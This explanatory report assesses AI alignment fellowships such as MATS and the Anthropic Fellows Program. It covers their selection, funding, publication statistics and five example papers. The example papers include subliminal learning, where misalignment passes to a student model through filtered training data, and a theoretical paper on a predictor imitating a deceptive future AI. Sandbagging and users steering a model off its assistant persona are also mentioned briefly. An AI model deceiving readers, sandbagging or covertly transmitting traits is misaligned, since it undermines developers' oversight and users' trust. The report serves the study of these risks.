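# What mentored alignment fellowships such as MATS have produced, and how to judge it

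## What a mentored alignment fellowship is

A mentored alignment fellowship is a funded programme lasting several months in which a newcomer does AI alignment research under a named senior researcher. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, including systems whose work people can no longer check step by step. Research on it ranges from mathematical theory about when people can trust an artificial agent to experiments on the inner workings of current language models.

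The best-known programme is MATS, a non-profit based in Berkeley, California, with a second office in London. The AI company Anthropic runs the other prominent one, the Anthropic Fellows Program. Participants in both are usually called "fellows", though MATS used to call them "scholars".

### From application to paper

An applicant to MATS first picks one or more of seven tracks, which are broad research areas such as Empirical, Theory, and Policy & Governance. Each track contains several streams, each run by a mentor or team of mentors who select their own fellows. Applicants first go through a central screen, in which a language model grades much of the material. Those who pass apply to particular streams, whose mentors often interview them and set work tests. Mentors and applicants then rank each other, and a matching procedure uses the rankings to give each successful applicant a single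 offer, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, some 600 reached the streams and roughly 120 received offers, according to the MATS selection analysis, a set of statistical reports published online in May 2026.

For the 12 weeks from June to August 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 compute budget for training and running AI models, and housing, meals, travel and office space. The stipends and compute alone come to $3.24 million for 120 fellows. Fellows starting in January 2027 get a larger stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all. MATS has also doubled the compute limit for technical streams to $16,000 a month, while the limit for other streams is $8,000.

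The fellow settles on a project in the first week or two, and how much say the fellow has depends on the stream, as MATS's *Summer 2026* page shows. The mentors of a cybersecurity stream assign the direction and let the fellow choose the tactics. A stream in agent foundations (the theory of what an agent is and when one could trust it) starts with a discussion of the mentor's current research and aims to fix a topic by week two. The largest group, the "megastream", opens with a session run by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects. Fellows have about a week to try some out before submitting preferences. Whoever pitched a project then becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones.

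Fellows then spend 40 hours a week on research. MATS tells them to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Over 12 weeks, that comes to at least 12 hours of a senior researcher's time, compared with 480 hours of the fellow's own. Some streams offer well over the minimum. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, two or three hours a week is not unusual, and the agent foundations stream adds a two-hour group meeting to the individual hour. Arthur Conmy, who mentors work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), holds his weekly hour as a group meeting and adds individual calls as needed. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps with strategy, obstacles and coordination.

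Fellows submit a written research plan midway through the fellowship and present their work at a symposium at the end. In winter 2023–24, MATS alumni graded the plans, and MATS reported a median score of 76 out of 100.

Twelve weeks is short for a machine-learning paper, and many projects continue into the extension phase, a further 6 to 12 months of funded research. Fellows need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement to get in. The extension provides compute and $7,680 a month, which MATS's *Summer 2022* page describes as covering stipend and housing. Fellows in the megastream often finish their projects during the extension, and MATS says the usual result is a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author.

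MATS has described the odds of an extension in two ways. In a notice for the autumn 2026 cohort, it wrote that over 80% of fellows receive one. On its other pages, it gives the figure as about 80% of the fellows *who apply*, which is a weaker claim because it leaves out fellows who did not apply.

### How MATS grew

MATS began in the winter of 2021–22 as a much smaller and narrower program. In December 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) described a trial of what it then called the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program. The organisers asked discussion leaders on an introductory course, the Cambridge AGI safety fundamentals, to name promising participants, and interviewed the people they named. Those chosen spent six weeks on a paid trial at 10 hours a week, working through a reading list by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher and then the only mentor. Each wrote a piece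 explaining and extending existing alignment research. Hubinger judged the results and decided who would go on to two months of original research on problems from his list.

Even in this first version, selection and teaching were hard to separate, because the trial taught the participants something and was also used to choose among them.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave three grants totalling $195,000 towards the first two-month programme, and the second cohort received $1,008,127, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. By summer 2023 MATS had 60 fellows in its research phase. For winter 2024–25 it accepted 77, fewer than it had hoped, partly because it could not bring in as many additional mentors as it wanted. The summer 2026 cohort, with a planned 120 fellows and 100 mentors, was the largest to that date. MATS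 added a 10-week cohort in autumn 2026, which took it from two cohorts a year to three. It had 631 alumni according to its notice for winter 2027.

The subject matter has widened. The first cohort was meant to produce alignment theorists, whereas the current tracks include systems security, biosecurity and founding new organisations, and MATS now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. Comparing an early cohort with a late one therefore means comparing programmes with different aims. The programme has also gone from one mentor for a whole cohort to nearly one per fellow, but many of the hundred mentors share projects, so the ratio is a poor guide to how many hours each fellow gets.

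### Anthropic's programme and the smaller ones

Anthropic announced its programme in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It said that it had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the preceding year, and that supporting technical people in their first safety research, whatever their experience, had sped up work on its own priorities. It wanted every fellow to finish with a first-author or joint first-author paper.

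The programme now lasts four months and starts new cohorts several times a year. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) puts the stipend at a little over $65,000 for the four months, with about $15,000 a month for compute. Together these come to about $125,000 per fellow, compared with $27,000 at MATS in summer 2026, though MATS also provides housing and meals. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* reports that the $3,850 weekly stipend is for fellows in the United States, while those in Britain get £2,310 a week and those in Canada get 4,300 Canadian dollars. Mentors pitch project ideas, as in the MATS megastream, and fellows choose among them and shape the project with the mentor. Fellows are not Anthropic employees, and they work mainly with openly available models and public interfaces.

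Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Not all of them did strictly alignment research, since two of the programme's five workstreams, reinforcement learning and machine learning systems, concern how to train large models and run them efficiently. A count of Anthropic fellows' output can therefore include work that has little to do with alignment. Credit is also hard to divide between the two big programmes because Anthropic's researchers mentor in both.

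Several smaller programmes vary the same ingredients:

- LASR Labs, in London, runs full-time for 13 weeks and puts three or four people under one supervisor to write one paper, so the mentor's attention goes to a team, as LASR Labs describes it. The stipend was £11,000 in summer 2026, according to Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, and £15,000 for winter 2027, according to Ogar (2026), in *London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs Winter 2027 (£15,000 stipend)*.
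- SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is remote and part-time and lasts three months. SPAR asks mentees for 5 to 20 hours a week, and SPAR lets mentors commit anywhere from 2 to 10. In 2025 SPAR's *Mentor* listing called it a volunteer programme.
- AI Safety Camp also runs online and part-time for about three months, largely with volunteers. They join a team under whoever proposed the project, who need not be a senior researcher.
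- Astra, which the Berkeley non-profit Constellation runs, pays fellows to work full-time for roughly three to six months with an established researcher.
- The OpenAI Safety Fellowship began on 14 September 2026 and runs to 5 February 2027, with mentoring from OpenAI staff and desks at Constellation but no access to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Its pay matches Anthropic's: $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for compute, as reported in Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026).

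SPAR comes closest to offering mentoring without a salary. It isn't a useful comparison with the paid fellowships, though, because its participants are also part-time and often much earlier in their careers. SPAR looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS fellow, so people who have just finished one programme may be mentoring in another.

### What there is to judge

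All these programmes assume that, with funding, able people from physics, mathematics or software engineering can make progress on alignment within months. The main question for anyone who funds or joins them is whether this is true. A narrower question is whether mentoring adds anything to a salary. A funder who only wanted more alignment researchers could give newcomers grants to work alone, or give research organisations money to hire them. Defenders of fellowships usually argue that a mentor passes on research taste, the judgement needed to make open-ended choices such as which problem to work on and which result to trust.

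A more modest account of mentoring is that mentors mainly steer projects. Conmy tells applicants to his MATS stream that he finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to execute quickly. If most mentors mainly steer, a good paper may reflect the mentor's judgement even if the fellow has acquired none of it.

A fellowship has four kinds of output to judge: the papers, the careers of its alumni, the organisations they found, and the judgement they learn from their mentors. Counting these is only a start, because what matters to a funder is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Counts can be misleading for two reasons. One is the selection effect, the part of alumni success that comes from admitting people who would have succeeded anyway, which could be large in a programme that makes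 offers to about one applicant in eighteen. The other is displacement, where an alumnus takes a job that an equally good person would otherwise have filled, so the field gains nothing.

The evidence comes from four sources. The first is the programmes' own claims, mostly published in recruitment notices. MATS, for instance, reports on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The second is surveys of fellows and alumni, which capture things outsiders cannot see but depend on who answers and how well they can guess what they would have done otherwise. The third is audits and analyses by outsiders, some of which concern what the programmes offer more than what they achieve. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, for example, Garg sorted the advertised projects of MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Pivotal fellowship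 by research theme. The fourth is the MATS selection analysis, which has by far the most detail on applicants.

This last source is a set of 31 unsigned statistical reports, marked as generated on 10 May 2026. The reports appear to rest on MATS's internal data, since they use application records, an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 and mentors' ratings of fellows that look confidential. Their stated purpose is to help design selection for the autumn 2026 cohort. Notes about bugs fixed mid-run, and a remark that an issue was "Saved to project memory", suggest that an AI coding agent did some of the work, though the site does not confirm this. The underlying records are not public, so outsiders cannot rerun the analyses.

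Several written conclusions do not match the tables above them. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that application data explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings in every cohort, but its own table gives 8%, 34% and 26% for the three cohorts. The sample sizes for the first two cohorts also differ between reports, with 57 and 67 fellows in *C2* and 37 and 58 in the overview, *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery*. In *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the text gives the share of fellows whom mentors rate at 8 out of 10 or better as around 25–35%, but the table ranges from 22% to 40%.

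The mismatch most relevant to mentoring is in the alumni survey report. According to its text, connections and a stronger résumé dominate the ways alumni say MATS helped them, with skill named less often. In the table, however, increased research or technical skill comes first with 32 respondents, ahead of the résumé with 30 and connections with 24. Combining the résumé, connections and mentors' references gives 75 mentions against 32 for skill, which partly supports the text, but the result then depends on the grouping. The analysis warns that the survey was opt-in and skews towards engaged and successful alumni. The tables are still worth using, and they are more reliable than the takeaways printed below them.

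## Counting the papers

MATS summarizes its research output by counting papers and citations. In an email inviting applications for summer 2026, Eric Dhan, who works in operations at MATS, wrote that participants had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,800 citations. When recruiting for the autumn cohort that June, Dhan (2026) gave totals of more than 200 papers and over 12,300 citations in *Apply by Jun. 7*. The highest figures are from September 2026, when MATS claimed more than 220 papers and over 19,000 citations on its homepage. MATS does not update all its pages together, and its page for winter 2027 still has the lower totals from August.

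| Where MATS made the claim | Fellows | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum notice for summer 2026 | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 49 |
| Email for summer 2026 | 450+ | 150+ | 7,800+ | 52 |
| Forum notice for autumn 2026 | 527 | 200+ | 12,300+ | 62 |
| Forum notice for winter 2027 | 631 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 79 |
| Homepage, September 2026 | 631 | 220+ | 19,000+ | 86 |

The citation total grows even when fellows write nothing new, because papers from earlier cohorts keep being cited. For example, the two summer 2026 announcements, MATS's forum notice and Dhan's email, both listed "150+" papers, but the email listed 400 more citations. The email's count may include a few new papers, though new papers rarely have many citations in their first weeks.

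The total number of papers has risen by almost half, mainly because more people have gone through the programme. At each date in the table, MATS had roughly one paper for every three fellows.

### A few papers have most of the citations

The average of 86 citations per paper is well above what a typical MATS paper gets. MATS also reports an h-index of 59, which means that 59 of its papers have at least 59 citations each, but it does not have 60 papers with at least 60. If the list has 220 papers, at least 161 of them have 59 citations or fewer, so the median is at most 59.

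The same figures set a minimum for how concentrated the citations are. Those 161 papers can have at most 161 × 59 = 9,499 citations between them, which leaves at least 9,501 of the 19,000 for the top 59. So about a quarter of the papers have at least half of the citations. Their true share is probably much higher, since this calculation assumes every other paper has the maximum of 59.

Citation counts vary widely even within one early cohort. On MATS's page for summer 2022, a forum post on strange tokens in GPT models has 18 citations, and a paper on how small neural networks learn group operations has 144. A citation total mostly reflects how a few older papers have done, and a funder can learn very little from it about the latest cohort.

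### The share of fellows who publish

The share of fellows who have published at all is a better measure, because one famous paper cannot raise it much. The data come from *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a report in the MATS selection analysis that gives the number of fellows in each cohort and how many have at least one paper in a tracker of alumni publications.

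In its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, MATS calls that phase "5.1" and the previous extension "4.1", and later cohorts follow the same numbering. The selection analysis counts each person only under their last cohort. A fellow who did the main programme and then the extension therefore appears under 5.1, and the 5.0 row contains only people who stopped after the main programme.

| Cohort | Main programme only (".0") | Extension (".1") | Both together |
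|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 5 to 8 pooled | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) | 203 of 295 (69%) |
| 9 | | | 12 of 87 (14%) |

Across cohorts 5 to 8, 203 of 295 fellows had at least one paper, or 69%. Including cohort 9 would lower the figure to 215 of 382, or 56%, but this would be misleading. Fellows in cohort 9 had had about six months to publish, whereas those in cohort 6 had had about two years. Cohort 9 also has no separate extension row, so its 87 fellows include people who might still go on to one. (Another table in the same report has 13 published fellows for this cohort, not 12, which makes little difference.)

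Cohort 8 probably has papers still to come too. In MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, a third of the 18 respondents from the 8.1 group had published. By May 2026 the tracker had papers for 63% of the group. The survey overrepresented successful alumni, so the real increase may have been larger. A fair comparison would measure each cohort over the same period, for example by the share of fellows with a paper within 12 months of finishing. Outsiders cannot calculate this because the published tables contain no dates.

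Citations per fellow depend on the cohort's age in the same way. The mean is 41.7 for the 5.0 group and 2.2 for cohort 9. The median fellow in cohort 9 has no papers, and all of the cohort's citations come from the 12 fellows who have published.

### Why extension fellows publish more

Fellows who did the extension published more often in every cohort, and the extra months seem to have helped. Fellows in the spring 2024 extension told MATS that the 10-week main programme had left them far from publishable results, and that the extension gave them four months to finish.

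But fellows had to pass a second round of selection to get into the extension. That spring 50 applied and MATS accepted 36. They needed their mentor's endorsement, outside funding, and a research plan that did well with reviewers, who were MATS alumni and contractors. A fellow whose project was going well was more likely to meet all three conditions, and also more likely to publish with or without the extra time. This selection also lowers the rate in the ".0" rows, because many of the strongest projects have moved out of them.

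The extension has also become much less selective. It included 33 of the 75 fellows in cohort 6, but 75 of the 96 in cohort 8. The fall from 94% in 6.1 to 63% in 8.1 is therefore partly due to a broader group, as well as less time to publish. Counting main programme and extension fellows together avoids this problem, so 69% is a better summary of MATS than the 94% in its best row.

### Who is missing from the count

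The denominator is missing some fellows. MATS's retrospective on winter 2023–24 lists 63 fellows in cohort 5, but the selection analysis lists only 51 under 5.0 and 5.1. Some of the other 12 may have returned for a later cohort and been counted there. The publication rate for cohort 5 is 65% without the 12. Including them, it would be 52% if none of them published and 71% if all of them did.

Surveys have a larger problem of this kind. All ten cohort 5 alumni who answered the 2025 survey reported a publication, compared with 65% in the tracker. A survey is also the main source for the first four MATS programmes. MATS reported in 2024 that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, but only 72 people, or 46% of those alumni, responded. The true rate could be anywhere from about 31%, if none of the others had published, to about 85%, if all of them had.

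Anthropic claims that over 65% of fellows in its programme as a whole have published work from their fellowship. In a notice on the University of Chicago's graduate school website, it also claims that "over 80% of fellows produced papers" in "one of our earlier cohorts", but the notice does not name the cohort.

Anthropic's 65% and MATS's 69% measure different things. Anthropic counts only work from the fellowship itself, which is stricter than tracking what alumni publish afterwards. But "work" is broader than papers, and Anthropic's examples include open-source tools. Its figure may also include fellows who have only just finished, like cohort 9 at MATS. These numbers are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the two programmes.

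### What counts as a paper

The publication rate can change by a factor of two depending on what counts as a publication. In the 2025 survey, 68 of 106 respondents (64%) reported some publication, but only 35 (33%) reported a paper at a top conference. A count should separate peer-reviewed papers from preprints, which researchers post online without review, and from forum posts. Otherwise a short post counts as much as a paper at a major conference. In the 2024 survey, the most common type of publication (45%) was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write.

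MATS itself has blurred this distinction. In one part of its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, it writes that 75% of fellows published in some form and that 57% of those had a conference acceptance. Elsewhere, it gives 57% as the share of the whole cohort with a peer-reviewed paper. In a cohort of 36, the first version means about 15 people and the second about 20. Both counts are rough, since the surveys behind the retrospective reached only 16 and 18 people.

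Forecasts do not belong in the count either. MATS reported that mentors judged that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated in cohort 5 "could achieve" a first-author paper at a top conference. The mentors gave this opinion about ability before most of the papers could have appeared.

Still, it would be wrong to exclude all work that wasn't peer reviewed. The post on strange tokens started a line of work that MATS lists among the research agendas its fellows helped develop. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025) released a model for forecasting AI progress as a website, which a count of conference papers would miss. It makes sense to report each type of output separately.

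### Whose paper is it?

Most machine-learning papers have several authors, and the first has usually done most of the work. Counting papers with *any* fellow as an author can therefore credit a programme for work to which its fellow contributed little. MATS's homepage features a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, on which the fellow, Meg Tong, is the second of 19 authors. On the group operations paper, the fellow, Bilal Chughtai, is the first of three. Both papers count equally in an any-author count, and neither MATS's totals nor the cohort table separates them. Separating them requires checking the notes on authorship as well as the order of names, since joint first authors can be listed second or third.

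Adding up papers fellow by fellow creates a different error, because a paper with two fellows on it counts twice. One recent paper on MATS's homepage, about extracting hidden reasoning from commercial models, has two fellows among its eight authors. The medians in the selection analysis suggest how common this might be. In the 6.1 group, for example, the median fellow has three papers, so at least 17 of the 33 have three or more. By the same reasoning, the rows for cohorts 5 to 9 add up to at least 287 papers if each fellow's papers count separately. MATS was then claiming just over 200 papers for all its cohorts. Either fellows share many papers or the tracker includes papers that MATS leaves out of its total, and probably both.

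Double counting can also happen between organisations. Fellows in the spring 2024 extension generally had funding from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, another AI safety grantmaker. MATS and the funder could each list the resulting paper, and so could a second fellowship if one of its own fellows was a co-author. Anyone adding up the output of several programmes needs a list of titles to find papers counted more than once.

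A count based on publication dates can also credit the programme with research it did not start, since a PhD student may arrive with a half-finished paper and submit it during the fellowship. A tracker that follows alumni indefinitely could include papers from their later jobs. Joseph Bloom, a cohort 5 alumnus, now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute that has published on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A strict cut-off date would exclude such papers, but it could also miss work that began in the fellowship. One alumnus told MATS in 2024 that they were trying to turn an idea from their fellowship into a PhD project, and any paper from it might appear years after the programme.

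In such cases, a paper's acknowledgements are a better guide than the dates on MATS's website, since authors often name the programme that supported their work. The website's summer 2022 page lists the strange tokens post under April 2026 and the group operations paper under May 2026, although both came out in 2023.

Papers that belong mainly to the mentor are the hardest to count. Johannes Treutlein, a fellow in summer 2022, writes on MATS's homepage that the programme matched him with Evan Hubinger and "helped me get involved in his projects". One of these became *Conditioning Predictive Models*, with Hubinger as lead author. The forecasting website is similar in that it updates models the team had already published, and although two of its four authors were MATS fellows, neither is the first author. The fellows may have done a great deal on both projects, but a programme that claims to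 turn newcomers into researchers should count such work as a contribution to someone else's project, separately from papers where a fellow led the research. Whether the mentors would have finished these projects without the fellows can't be judged from authorship alone.

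## What the papers found

To learn whether the findings were right and whether anyone used them, a funder needs to read individual papers and the later work that tested them, not just count papers. Fellows led or jointly led four of the five projects discussed here. A fellow had a supporting role in the fifth, a theoretical paper.

All five are better known than a typical fellowship paper. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, gives some idea of the usual standard. Its review of its 2024 programme highlighted a mentor's description of one output as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). PIBBSS chose that paper as an example of its strong outputs, so many of the others were probably weaker.

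### Sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the activity of a language model's artificial neurons to try to work out what the model is computing. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A possible explanation is *superposition*, where a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or pattern of activity across many neurons. If a layer's activity is a list of 512 numbers, at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, and any more must overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

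Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover these directions. They ran small open models from the Pythia family on web text and recorded the activity at one layer as a vector x, which had 512 numbers in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. They then trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few "features" from a learned dictionary:

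c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is the direction of one feature, and c lists how active each feature is. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The reconstruction x̂ should be close to x, so training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two terms. A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so a newcomer with a small budget could afford many runs.

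To test whether the features made sense to people, the researchers gave GPT-4 passages on which a feature was highly active and asked it to describe what the feature responded to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. A feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while the description "actions performed by a subject or object" did not help predict its feature's activity.

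On average, the features scored much better than single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods (principal component analysis and independent component analysis). But this advantage shrank in later layers, and there was hardly any in the final layer.

They also checked whether the features affected what the model did. In one task, the model completes a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to the only other person mentioned, Bob. They ran a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, copied some of the feature activity from that run into the original, and measured how close the output came to that of the Vanessa version. They needed fewer and smaller edits with sparse features than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that it came from sparsity.

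The dictionary also lost a lot of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer of the smaller model with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

The idea came from earlier work by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, and Sharkey is the last author of the 2023 paper. Only one of its three joint first authors, Hoagy Cunningham, lists MATS as an affiliation. According to the acknowledgements, MATS "greatly helped" him, but the Long-Term Future Fund supported another of the three, Logan Riggs, and Open Philanthropy supported the fourth author, Robert Huben. MATS can fairly claim only part of the credit for this paper. The order of names also depends on the version, since Huben comes first in the entry for the conference paper in the reference list of *What Does a Sparse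 Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026).

Anthropic published a study using a similar method in October 2023, a month after the preprint, and applied the method to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. The method therefore scaled far beyond the Pythia models. Anthropic's work probably generated much of the later interest, so the fellowship paper shouldn't be credited with all of it.

Cunningham and colleagues had hoped their work would help to list all of a model's features, which might then make it possible to guarantee that the model would not deceive people. But by 2024–25 many researchers had given up on finding a single technique that would explain everything, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field. Teams that mapped the features of the same model got different maps. A feature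 that seemed to stand for "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text unrelated to religion. For practical jobs such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

Cunningham and colleagues had already found a hint of this in their 2023 paper. When they varied the sparsity penalty, they saw a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no point at which one dictionary was clearly the right one. They took this as some evidence that a layer's activity has no single correct breakdown into features.

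*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) still recommends sparse autoencoders, but for the narrower purpose of finding concepts that researchers did not know to look for. An incomplete dictionary of concepts can be useful for that, whereas a guarantee against deception would require a nearly complete one.

### Open-source circuit tracing

Features are more informative if researchers can see how they affect one another. Cunningham and colleagues traced these effects for a feature that predicts closing parentheses. They switched off features in the previous layer one at a time and ranked them by how much this reduced the parenthesis feature's activity. Repeating the process for earlier layers gave a tree of causes.

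An *attribution graph* is a more developed version of this idea. It traces one model output back to the features that contributed to it, and those features back to earlier ones. A researcher can change the value of a feature and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. This check matters because the graph shows only some of the steps behind an output.

According to Anthropic, two of its fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, worked on open-source circuit-tracing tools with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. The tools let people outside the company trace circuits in supported models, then annotate and test the resulting graphs.

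The fellows turned an existing method into tools that other researchers could use. Anthropic's interpretability team, including both mentors, had published the method in March 2025, before the fellows released their tools. Anthropic therefore gives the fellows too much credit when it writes in a recruitment notice that they "introduced a new method" and released it.

Such a tool has no main finding for a later study to overturn, so its value depends on how people use it. For a funder, building one may be a better use of a few months than another small experiment, since many groups can share the same tools. But it is weaker evidence that a fellow has learned to choose research problems, because the mentors had already chosen the method.

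### Subliminal learning

The most surprising result in this group is *subliminal learning*, where one model picks up a trait from data that another model generated, even though the data seems unrelated to the trait. Anthropic lists the fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le first on the project, with Samuel Marks and Owain Evans among the mentors, but it does not say who thought of the experiment.

For example, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything other than numbers and separators. They then trained a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats, and asked for its favourite animal. The student named cats more often than it had before this training.

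According to Anthropic's summary, misalignment can also spread from a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs, even when researchers filter the data rigorously, but only if the two share the same base model. A company that trains one model on another's outputs might therefore not prevent this by removing everything objectionable from the data.

Other teams soon looked for the mechanism. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens (the units of text a model handles) are entangled, so that making one more likely also makes an unrelated one more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait was passed on through the tokens on which the teacher and student would have made different predictions. When they left these tokens out of training, the effect disappeared.

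The most critical reassessment comes from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a cheap way of fine-tuning, or further training, a model. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, α controls the size of the correction, and r is the *rank*, which limits how complex the correction can be. This α is unrelated to the one in the autoencoder. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The original experiments on an open model used rank 8.

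Nief and colleagues varied the rank. In each experiment, they trained a student model on 10,000 number sequences, then collected 100 answers to each of 50 questions. They repeated most experiments with six separately generated datasets. The table shows how often the open model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Without this training, the rate was 8.9%.

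| LoRA rank | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 9.1% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 16 | 22.0% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 64 | 46.3% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 256 | 22.0% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The effect peaks at a middling rank and is almost gone by rank 512. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, it disappears.

The best rank also depends on the trait. Cats did best at rank 8, which was also the rank used in the original work, while eagles did best at rank 64. The original team had found the effect in Qwen for only cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues found it for several more animals at higher ranks, but never for dolphins. They also found the effect in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

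The student also needed the same system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, in training and testing. The 50.4% for wolves comes from students that had Qwen's default prompt both times. When Nief and colleagues removed the prompt for the test, the figure fell to 12.9%. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, it was 19.9%. This is well above the baseline, probably because the ChatGPT prompt itself makes wolves a more common answer. Students trained with an empty prompt had almost the same result when tested with it, 18.8%.

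Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA correction on and off at individual words to find where in the text the learned preference took effect. Leaving it on only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, while leaving it on everywhere except that word removed most of it.

These results narrow the original finding but don't overturn it. With the ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing, students mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers. The effect can be this strong under plausible conditions, since LoRA is a common method and a company might well use one prompt for both training and deployment.

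The critique has limits. The original team had also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but Nief and colleagues concentrated on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. They studied preferences for things like animals, trees and bands, and it is unclear how far the results apply to the spread of misalignment. The original claim that a trait can pass through unrelated data has held up, but it is no longer reasonable to assume that this happens whenever one model trains on another's output.

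### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the helpful assistant, the character a chatbot plays by default, to a single direction in the model's internal activity.

Researchers can find a direction like this without building a full dictionary of features. Astral Codex Ten explains the simplest method with a model of three neurons. If their average activity is 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the model processes text about cats, the line from zero to that point gives a direction for cats. The position of any other state x along a direction v is x·v/‖v‖. A high value means the state points strongly towards the concept.

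The Assistant Axis is a direction along which a model moves towards or away from its default assistant character. It also appears to reflect the kinds of character that the assistant draws on. Users can deliberately prompt a model away from the assistant end, and it can also drift away during some kinds of ordinary conversation. A developer who tests a chatbot only at the start of a conversation could therefore miss behaviour that appears later. Measuring the model's position on the axis might reveal the drift, though a single direction is unlikely to capture a whole character.

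According to the acknowledgements, the research took place under both MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, so both programs could count the paper as their output. They include thanks to Cem Anil for "early mentorship on the research", which shows that he helped but not whether he proposed the research question. The paper dates from January 2026, and it will take more time to learn how widely the axis applies.

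### A theoretical paper

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), led by Evan Hubinger with the MATS fellow Johannes Treutlein as a co-author, examines what would follow if a language model were simply a very good predictor of what happens in the world. A user could then get help by describing a situation in which something useful is likely to come next. For example, the user might give the model the opening of a future paper by an excellent alignment researcher and ask it to predict the rest.

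By the date on the paper, its most likely author might be another AI system. An accurate predictor would then write what that system would write, even if the system were trying to mislead its readers. The research paper discusses ways to reduce this risk, such as describing situations in which a human author is more likely. Better prediction alone does not solve the problem, because the accurate prediction could be harmful.

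No single experiment could confirm or refute this argument, which depends on how well "predictor" describes real models. *The Assistant Axis* examines the related question of how a trained model represents the character it is playing, but does not test whether a future model would imitate a deceptive AI.

The paper is weaker evidence than the other four of what a fellowship produces. The research question was probably Hubinger's, since Treutlein joined an existing project. But the paper shows that fellowships can support work without experiments, which a funder who looked only at benchmarks and software would miss.

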